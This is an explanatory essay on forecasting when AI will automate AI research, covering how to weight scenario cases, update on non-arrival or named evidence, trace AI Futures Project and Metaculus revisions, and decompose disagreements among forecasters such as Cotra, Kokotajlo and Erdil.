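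## Combining the cases into one forecast and revising it

A forecaster who has estimated when language models might automate AI research, and how long a successor would take if they can't, has separate forecasts for different futures. To combine them, she weights each one by the probability of its future:

P(event by *t*) = sum over all cases of P(case) × P(event by *t*, given that case)

The cases must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. If the event is the full automation of AI research, three cases are enough:

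- In the sufficient case, language models automate AI research before any successor does.
- In the assist case, they fall short but do enough research to bring a successor much sooner.
- In the dead-end case, they fall short and hardly speed up the search.

A successor might also reach the forecast milestone first, even though language models would eventually have reached it. This outcome counts under the assist case or the dead-end case, depending on how much the language models helped develop the successor.

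All the numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Case | Probability | Event by end of 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60% | 50% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Assist | 20% | 16% | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Dead end | 20% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| Combined | 100% | 34% | 66% | 76% | 84% |

The combined chance by 2030 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 16% + 0.2 × 4%, or 34%. By 2035 it is 0.6 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 66%, so the median falls in mid-2033. A forecaster who gives the sufficient case 75%, the estimate reached earlier for automated research, and splits the rest equally between the other two cases gets 40% by 2030 and 75% by 2035.

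### When nothing has arrived

Suppose 2035 ends and nobody has automated AI research. The forecaster multiplies each case's original probability by the chance that it would have produced no arrival by then:

- Sufficient: 0.6 × 10% = 6%
- Assist: 0.2 × 50% = 10%
- Dead end: 0.2 × 90% = 18%

These add up to 34%, the original chance of reaching the end of 2035 without the event. Dividing each by 34% gives new probabilities of 18% for the sufficient case, 29% for the assist case and 53% for the dead-end case. The probability of the dead-end case has risen from one in five to more than half solely because the event hasn't happened.

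The forecast therefore moves later because the early dates have passed and because probability has shifted from the cases with an early arrival to the slower ones. In the example, the median at the start of 2027 was mid-2033, six and a half years away. At the start of 2036, it is about 2050, about 14 years away.

Forecasters who forget to revise the case probabilities will greatly overestimate the chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040. That chance is 29% with the revised probabilities, but it would be 52% with the original 60%, 20% and 20%.

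A forecaster can also become less certain about the date when the predicted AI doesn't arrive. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wrote that if timelines look longer, the uncertainty in the right tail spreads over more years. Compute and staff also grow more slowly in later years, so each extra step takes longer.

The same mixture can give a forecast both an early peak and a long tail. In the example, the annual chance of arrival averages 8.5% from 2027 to 2030, 6.4% over the next five years, 2% in the late 2030s and 0.8% in the 2040s. The peak comes mainly from the sufficient case, because language models are improving fast now and the growth of compute will probably slow around 2030. After 2050, 16% of the probability remains, and about four fifths of it comes from the dead-end case. Astral Codex Ten observes that the people who still give remote dates are mostly those who expect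 the current paradigm to fail. A forecaster who is unsure whether it will fail should put some probability on those remote dates and some on the optimists' early ones.

### Errors in combining the cases

Several common mistakes change the totals in the example a great deal:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2035 | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 34% | 66% | |
| One trend applied to every case, or no weight on a successor | 50% | 90% | Hardly any probability after the 2030s |
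| A successor that never arrives | 30% | 54% | The curve levels off at 60% |
| Cases treated as independent races | 60% | 96% | The total is higher than in any single case |

A forecaster who extrapolates one trend for all the cases may admit that language models could fall short, but her forecast doesn't account for that possibility. Another sign of this problem is that a single parameter controls the whole forecast, as METR found with the AI Futures Model's time-horizon setting. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo considered addressing this by including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend's slope.

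A simpler remedy is to adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from his own parameters. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The effect is the same as giving 80% weight to the model and 20% to a slower case with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. A forecaster who writes down the slower case can explain what it contains and revise it later.

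A forecaster who gives the successor cases zero weight also can't raise that weight later, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. If language models stalled for ten years, this forecaster could only keep postponing the same prediction. People who argue that language models are a dead end and conclude that AGI isn't coming often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a successor will never arrive. In the example, that assumption would mean a 40% chance that nobody ever automates AI research.

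Conditional forecasts are easy to misquote because headlines often omit the condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) is subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, but the forecast in the text assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who accepts that forecast but thinks a slowdown is possible should therefore give 2027 a lower probability.

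Forecasters can lose track of what their forecasts are conditional on. Until August 2026, AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. The group then decided to forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasts made before this change may therefore not be strictly comparable with later ones.

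The cases describe alternative futures, only one of which will happen, so the combined forecast is a weighted average of their probabilities. For 2030, it can't be higher than 50%, the highest of the three. Multiplying the cases' chances of failure would wrongly treat them as independent attempts, any of which could succeed. That gives 50% × 84% × 96%, or a 40% chance that all three fail, and so a 60% chance of success.

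The cases also depend on the same compute and funding. If investors pulled out of AI in 2029, language models would improve more slowly, and companies would have less money to search for a successor. A forecaster should then lower the successor cases as well as the sufficient case. When she estimates the successor cases, she should also assume that language models have disappointed investors, rather than carry over the spending growth from the sufficient case.

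### Naming the evidence in advance

A forecaster can read almost any news about AI as support for the view she already holds. To guard against this, she can write down in advance which observations would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments similarly set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. Their examples are AI that completes multiweek software projects by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They argue that either development would require revising the assumptions behind longer timelines.

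Companies that make bold predictions rarely supply intermediate ones, which let people judge a forecast before its final date. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He wished the company had made intermediate predictions, and he set out what would have to happen along the way.

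A useful observation has a deadline and a clear test, and its probability differs between the cases. The probabilities below are again illustrative:

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Sufficient | Assist | Dead end | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers judge AI-designed experiments as useful as those of experienced colleagues | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6 : 3 : 1 |
| AI completes software projects that take a team several weeks, without help | 90% | 80% | 45% | 2 : 1.8 : 1 |
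| Leading models stop improving on new tests for a year while training compute keeps growing | 5% | 25% | 50% | 0.1 : 0.5 : 1 |
| A system of a new kind matches language models with a tenth of the compute | 10% | 30% | 10% | 1 : 3 : 1 |

The ratio shows how likely the observation is under each case, relative to the dead-end case, which is set to 1. The multiweek software project is a dramatic achievement but weak evidence, because it is expected under both the sufficient and the assist case. Well-designed experiments are better evidence because they require judgement, and models have so far been worse at judgement than at coding.

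Suppose that by the end of 2028 researchers judge AI-designed experiments to be as useful as their colleagues'. The original odds of the three cases are 3 : 1 : 1. Multiplying these by 6 : 3 : 1 gives 18 : 3 : 1, so the sufficient case rises to 82%, the assist case falls to 14% and the dead-end case falls to 5%. If the chances within each case stay the same, the chance of automated research by 2035 rises from 66% to 81%. In practice, this result would probably also bring forward the dates within the sufficient case.

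If the deadline passes without the observation, the forecaster uses the chances of not seeing it in the three cases, which are 40%, 70% and 90%. The case probabilities become 43%, 25% and 32%, and the chance by 2035 falls to 54%.

The observation initially had a 44% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of the two possible revised forecasts is 0.44 × 81% + 0.56 × 54% = 66%, which matches the original forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, this average always equals her current forecast. If she can already tell which way she will revise, for example because every outcome on her list would move her dates earlier, she should revise now.

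The test has to be precise, because results that nearly meet it will be common. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If the forecaster had written only "AI reaches expert research taste", people could now argue about whether it had happened. The wording in the table excludes this result, because choosing well on a checkable task is easier than designing an experiment that specialists want to run.

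Kokotajlo published a list of this kind in December 2025. He said he would expect AGI sooner if time horizons kept growing at their current pace, but he thought this growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. AI revenue growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would also suggest shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less would suggest longer ones. He wanted better data on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. He correctly anticipated what would change his forecast in 2026, but without probabilities nobody can check whether he changed it by the right amount.

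### How AI Futures Project changed its dates

Few forecasters have documented their revisions as fully as AI Futures Project. In the table below, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The changes before 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date | Change in the median | Input that changed |
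|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland's AGI date: 2060 to 2050 | Faster progress than he expected on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI date: 2027 to 2028 | Mainly an argument about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work |
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI date: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the *AI 2027* model, and signs that AI tools were slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | Lifland's AGI date: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the new AI Futures Model |
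| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's automated coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | A faster doubling of time horizons, and a lower requirement |
| April 2026 | Lifland's automated coder: early 2032 to mid-2030 | A faster doubling of time horizons |
| November 2026 | All the authors: a superhuman AI researcher is now likely in 2027 | The present speed-up from AI |

Some of the largest changes came from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's estimates, the December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the group's previous model. Roughly two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before it fully automates coding. Revised time-horizon estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and an allowance for the compute that experiments need added about a year each. The group said these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

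The April 2026 revision came from new measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

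A threefold cut in the requirement removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that saves just over six months, or less if later doublings come faster, as they do in the model. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so most of the change must have come from something other than the lower requirement. Lifland's median moved about as far, although the update reports no change in his requirement. This suggests that the faster trend mattered most in both cases.

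By August, the group had two new ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed AI provides, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

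The present uplift is very uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. AI Futures Project thinks they probably exaggerate, but a constant exaggeration would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and thought this too low because the people who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part. Even with a starting uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's other figures give a date in spring 2030, so the exponential assumption matters more than the exact starting point.

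The group found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate the progress of language models, so their agreement helps to date the sufficient case but provides very little evidence about how likely that case is.

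In November, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that one would exist before 2029.

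The new figure is a weak basis for such a large change. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. By the same calculation, AI's contribution to the speed-up could be from 1.2 to 2.4 times. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tests, and outsiders can't check much of it. The authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Their conclusion could still be right, but a forecaster who shares these doubts should revise their forecast only part of the way toward it.

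In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were treating a mere possibility as the baseline. He also complained that many of the updates were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. He thought people could have predicted which way METR's report would shift their forecasts and should have revised them before it appeared.

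Lifland's earlier forecasts follow the same pattern. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five consecutive moves towards earlier dates suggest that each was too small, though his next two moves were towards later dates.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found a similar bias. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures for a continuation of the trend were too low. This is a reason to bring forward the dates in the sufficient case, but it is weaker evidence about the other two cases because the comparison did not measure how long a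 successor would take.

None of AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions gave a new estimate of how likely language models are to fall short. The forecasters had allowed for very late dates separately, in December 2025. Their model gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062. Lifland moved that date to 2085, and Kokotajlo left a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. A reader who gives more weight to a successor to language models can accept every measurement behind the 2026 revisions and still put much more probability on very late dates.

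### How the Metaculus date moved

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when "weakly general" AI will arrive, defined as a single system that can pass a specified set of tests. More than 1,600 people have made predictions. Early forecast dates have already passed, including the Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 from when traders on the prediction market Manifold opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

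At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. Two months later it was October 2027, and in late July 2026 it was August 2028. At another point in 2026 the site showed September 2027, so the date did not move steadily in one direction.

The change in the median from April 2027 to August 2028 does not necessarily reflect a loss of confidence in AI, because the median moves later as time passes without arrival. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it lay in the past by late July 2026. Half of the remaining 64% would be gone at about the 68% point of the old forecast, so the passage of time alone would move the median to around mid-2029, or somewhat earlier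 if the curve flattens gradually.

A forecaster whose only new information after August 2025 was that the system hadn't arrived would therefore have moved her median to a later date than Metaculus did. Metaculus users may even have become slightly more optimistic about the pace of progress. The calculation is only approximate, because new people joined and some existing users may not have updated their predictions.

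Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, but that in the second half of the year expectations moved to even later dates than before those models. This shift may explain part of the six-month move between August and October 2025, which is too large to result from two months of waiting alone.

Metaculus publishes almost nothing about why its median changes. Its users can vote on "key factors", and in October 2025 the most popular were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps had one vote, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid had none.

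The details of the question may also have mattered. One trader on Manifold bet against an arrival by the end of 2025 because a single system had to pass every test, including playing the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. A company could build a far more useful AI without ever entering it for these tests.

The date for Metaculus' stricter question, about the first "general" AI system, moved the other way in 2026, from April 2033 in February (according to Longterm Wiki's copy) to October 2032 in July. Unlike AI Futures Project's revisions, these changes can't be traced to a particular input, so a forecaster who adjusts her dates to follow Metaculus can't tell whether she is counting the same evidence twice.

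## Finding out what two forecasters disagree about

Nobody can trace a Metaculus date to its inputs, but two forecasters who write theirs down can find out which ones they disagree about:

1. Agree on the event.
2. Agree on the conditions.
3. Write both forecasts in the same components.
4. Replace one component of the first forecast with the value from the second.
5. See how far the gap closes, then restore that component and try the next.

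### The event and the conditions

One person's forecast can move by a decade or more depending on the event being forecast. Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and among the best-known forecasters with late dates, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). At about the same time, his median for US economic growth above 5% a year was 30 to 35 years or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. In April 2026, AI Futures Project updated Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder to mid-2028. That is about 30 years earlier than Erdil's date for economic growth, but the two forecasts are for very different events.

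The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did most office work as well as an average employee would not qualify, so these dates should be later than dates for the usual definition.

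Both medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and their unconditional median is later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions. Even so, a forecaster whose unconditional median is 2050 expects AGI sooner than the panel does, although the two dates match.

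### Swapping one component at a time

Suppose forecasters A and B both estimate the chance that someone will fully automate AI research by the end of 2035, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Both put it at 90% if current architectures suffice. They disagree about the probability that current architectures suffice, *p*, which A puts at 60% and B at 20%. They also disagree about the chance of full automation by then if a successor has to come first, which A puts at 30% and B at 8%.

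A's total is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%. B's is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 8%, or 24%. The gap is about 42 points.

| Forecast | *p* | Chance by 2035 if language models fall short | Total by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 0.6 | 30% | 66% |
| B's *p*, A's successor estimate | 0.2 | 30% | 42% |
| A's *p*, B's successor estimate | 0.6 | 8% | 57% |
| B's own | 0.2 | 8% | 24% |

Putting B's *p* into A's forecast lowers A's total by 24 points. Putting in B's successor estimate instead, while keeping A's *p*, lowers it by 9. These effects add up to 33 points, which leaves 9 unexplained.

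The same swaps change B's forecast more. Using A's *p* raises B's total by 33 points, to 57%, and using A's successor estimate raises it by 18, to 42%. The successor estimate matters only if language models fall short, which A considers 40% likely and B considers 80% likely, so the same 22-point difference between their successor estimates moves B's total twice as far as it moves A's.

Since neither starting point is more correct, it is fair to average each component's effect over both. On this measure, *p* explains about 28 points of the gap and the successor estimate about 13, which together account for all of it. With three components there are six orders of swapping, and the forecasters can average each component's effect over all six. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

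A and B should therefore begin with whether language models suffice. Settling that question alone would close about two thirds of the gap. They should also check the component they seem to agree on. They might both reach 90%, A by assuming that the event requires a lot of compute and that compute will grow fast, and B by assuming that it requires little and that compute will grow slowly. They would then have two more disagreements that happen to cancel.

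Swapping can also produce a forecast that nobody would hold. Someone who thinks language models lack many separate abilities will usually have a low *p* and also expect a long search for a successor. If A persuaded B to raise *p* by showing that most of those abilities are already present, B's successor estimate should rise too. The procedure measures how much each number contributes to the gap, but it doesn't show how far accepting one argument would move a forecaster.

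### Similar totals for different reasons

A forecaster's view of language models doesn't reliably indicate when they expect human-level AI. Yann LeCun thinks that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, yet Sarma and colleagues quote him as writing in October 2024 that reaching it "will take several years if not a decade". He added that the distribution has a long tail, but his central estimate still has human-level AI arriving by about 2034, which is earlier than many people with more faith in language models expect.

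Erdil's view is nearly the reverse. He expects remote work to be automated through more compute, more data and years of engineering, and his argument doesn't require a new architecture. He estimates that people whose jobs can be done remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and treats AI revenue of that size as the sign that AI has automated their work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles, which moves the date to around 2045. He compares AI with internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation.

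He also estimates the compute needed to run so many AI workers. If current trends in chip prices continue, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He expects the first AI workers to use at least as much computation as the people they replace, so this calculation gives about the same date.

Erdil puts the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30%. The leading AI developers' revenue has since grown severalfold, so they haven't yet had the slowdown he predicted, although he extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue rather than theirs.

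The table below adds two invented forecasters to A and B. The first doubts language models, as LeCun does, and the second, like Erdil, expects slow progress with the current approach. None of the numbers come from LeCun or Erdil.

| Forecaster | *p* | Chance by 2035 if language models suffice | Chance by 2035 if they fall short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Sceptic with an early date | 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 63% |
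| B | 0.2 | 90% | 8% | 24% |
| Believer with a late date | 0.8 | 35% | 10% | 30% |

A and the early sceptic differ by only 3 points. The averaged swaps show that A's higher *p* adds about 22 points to A's lead, and that the sceptic's confidence in a successor takes away about 19. If language models stalled in 2028, A's forecast would fall sharply and the sceptic's would barely change. B and the late believer are also fairly close, and the same stall would cut both their forecasts by about two thirds. But proof that language models suffice would raise B's forecast from 24% to 90% and the believer's only from 30% to 35%.

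### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

Habryka moderated *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue in 2023 between Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. All three gave a median date for the same event, the point at which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely.

| Forecaster | Median wait in 2023 | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Early 2025: still 2027 for AGI. April 2026: mid-2028 for an automated coder |
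| Cotra | 13 years | Early 2025: substantially sooner, and close to Ryan Greenblatt's view |
| Erdil | 40 years | Early 2025: 30 years. April 2025: about 20 years |

Greenblatt had placed himself about halfway between Cotra's 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's. The gap between Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo has narrowed, mostly because Cotra and Erdil, who had forecast later dates, moved towards Kokotajlo's forecast. Cotra moved mainly because AI systems improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Erdil cited faster progress in mathematical reasoning and revenue, but he thought progress in long-context coherence and agency was only on trend.

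Almost all of the 27-year gap between Erdil's and Cotra's forecasts came from whether a compute-based model like Tom Davidson's captures most of what matters. Erdil gave that a 50% chance. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If it was false, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose Cotra's forecast gave an 80% chance of AGI within 40 years. Erdil's overall 50% for the same period then implies only a 20% chance if the compute-based model fails, since half of 80% plus half of 20% is 50%.

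That 50% isn't quite Erdil's *p* because, as Cotra pointed out, the idea that enough compute leads to AGI also covers routes such as simulating evolution, whereas she and Kokotajlo were thinking of agents built from language models.

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about compute. His estimate of the training compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers, partly because he gave less weight to comparisons with the brain. He also thought developers could train a model mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on long ones. If "a few" means three, this difference explains about three years of their nine-year gap when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and more than five years when it grows 3.6-fold. Cotra also expected it to be harder to turn a capable model into a useful worker. Their assumptions about delays differed slightly too. Kokotajlo assumed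 that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year, while Cotra allowed for regulation and corporate caution in the tail of her distribution.

Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to become much better within a few years at transferring skills to unfamiliar tasks, but they drew different conclusions from this. Erdil took it as a reason to expect little acceleration of research or the economy. Cotra thought developers could get around this limit by training systems directly for AI research, and compared such systems to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. They disagreed about whether AI research requires this kind of transfer, so swapping their estimates of it would have changed neither forecast.

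Erdil said he would change his mind substantially if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter within about an hour of play. The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 scores come closer to this test than anything available in 2023, though practice on similar games may partly explain them.

### How the same evidence moved them

Kokotajlo then described a sequence of events from early 2024 to superintelligence in late 2026. All three gave their chance of AGI by 2027 at the start and after each step:

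| Imagined development | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| The model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A larger model plays some games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Researchers at AI companies become about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
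| AI does basically all of its company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Over the first four developments, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 rose 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. All three thought the evidence was roughly equally strong, and they ended far apart mainly because they had started far apart. In percentage points, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil still widened, from 44 at the start to 60 when researchers become twice as productive.

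Erdil's estimate rises from 30% to 95% in the last row, but only because he read that row as a description of AGI. He explained that he might hardly update if AI could automate research but not the other work of running an AI laboratory. The participants hadn't defined AGI for this exercise, so part of their apparent agreement at the end depends on an ambiguous event.

In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the stage at which researchers become twice as productive, a few months behind the schedule in his scenario. That is a good result for a scenario he wrote quickly as a thought experiment and did not present as his median forecast.

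### RAND's three disputes

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreements about AGI into three "cruxes", empirical questions whose answers lead to different forecasts. The capability crux is whether scaling existing deep learning is enough. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI-level systems would transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level at key cognitive tasks.

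Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the citations and revised the text. They corrected invented references and factual errors, and saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion.

The report still confuses some events. When it discusses the 69-year gap in the survey by Grace and colleagues, it defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the definition from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The mistake makes the gap look less puzzling than it is, because it replaces the harder event with an easier one.

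RAND's classification only partly matches the disputes over architecture, compute and research automation:

| Dispute | Closest RAND category | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Capability | RAND also includes whether scaling laws will continue to hold |
| Compute | None | RAND discusses compute as a forecasting method but not as a crux |
| Research automation | Takeoff | RAND concentrates on progress after human level, but automation also affects when AI reaches that level |
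| Choice of event | Diffusion | Adoption changes the date of economic effects more than the date of the capability |

The missing category is a weakness because it leaves no natural place for the main dispute between Kokotajlo and Cotra, who largely agreed that language models were the most likely route but disagreed about how much training the models would need. Merging the continuation of scaling laws with sufficiency also hides a useful distinction, because scaling laws could hold perfectly while the models still lacked an ability that the event requires.

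Diffusion is a useful addition when forecasting economic effects, and it isn't fully separate from capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Self-driving cars and AI booking agents have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. If this is right, slow adoption also delays capability. The limit would matter less for automated research if developers can train AI directly for research, as Cotra assumes, because a company can test such a system on its own staff.

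RAND also combines the cruxes into typical positions, each with a range of dates. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s, and people who expect a change of paradigm put AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2050s or later. LeCun's 2024 estimate is earlier than the second range, and Erdil's dates are later than the first. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hold mixed views. Readers who infer someone's AGI date from their opinion of language models will still often be wrong.

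RAND identifies a variant of the capability dispute in which current systems may also be unable to invent the architecture that would replace them. This possibility separates the dead-end case from the assist case in a combined forecast. It isn't reflected in the value of *p*, so two people with the same *p* can disagree about it and reach very different dates.

### Disagreements that remain

Some disagreements remain because forecasters started with different priors, the probabilities they held before looking at the evidence. In 2023 Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, because people can tell a compelling story for or against them and he didn't fully trust his ability to judge. Another participant thought this scepticism was a poor guide compared with models and debate. No single observation about AI can settle such a dispute, because it is about how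 far to trust arguments of any kind.

Even a modest difference in priors is hard to resolve by argument. Cotra gave about 25% to a scenario to which Kokotajlo gave about 50%, and noted that this amounted to one "bit" of evidence that one of them saw and the other didn't. A single observation that is three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false would move the odds from 1:3 to 1:1. People can acquire that much evidence from their colleagues or their own work without being able to say where it came from.

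Small gaps between forecasts may have no cause worth finding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but describes these guesses as unstable on reflection. If further thought might move one person's estimate by several points, a gap of that size between two people is mostly noise.

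Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust trends. Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's dates left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when people allow for the law. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans imagined step by step. He argued that nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in chips to allow for delays. But this reply works only if both sides accept the same trend, and Erdil extrapolates what people pay for AI rather than what it can do in tests, as Kokotajlo does. In 2025 Erdil pointed out that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and that extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would give a date a century or more away.

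The same observation can also be stronger evidence for one forecaster than for another. Early in 2025, Cotra still had no AI assistant good enough to book her travel. She said this was some evidence for later dates, because she had half expected useful assistants to appear well before superintelligence. Kokotajlo hardly updated, because he had expected them to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence. They agreed on what had happened but had different views about the order in which AI would acquire abilities.

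Other evidence doesn't distinguish between the views because both sides predicted it. Sarma and colleagues note that people who think scaling is enough and people who don't both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Tests on unfamiliar and messy work would be more informative. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of four big unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap so far include having AI managers run a real café and a real shop.

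The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was similarly split over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most confident quarter of its experts in 2025 put the chance at 81% or more, while the least confident quarter put it at 30% or less. Settling this question would not necessarily bring their AGI dates closer together, because an expert who doubts AI's ability to do messy work could become confident about mathematics and barely change her date.

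Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a test that bears more directly on their dispute. Kokotajlo doesn't write code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need, and Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within fifteen. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's position if it happens by around late 2027, when the four years end, and Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's if it doesn't.
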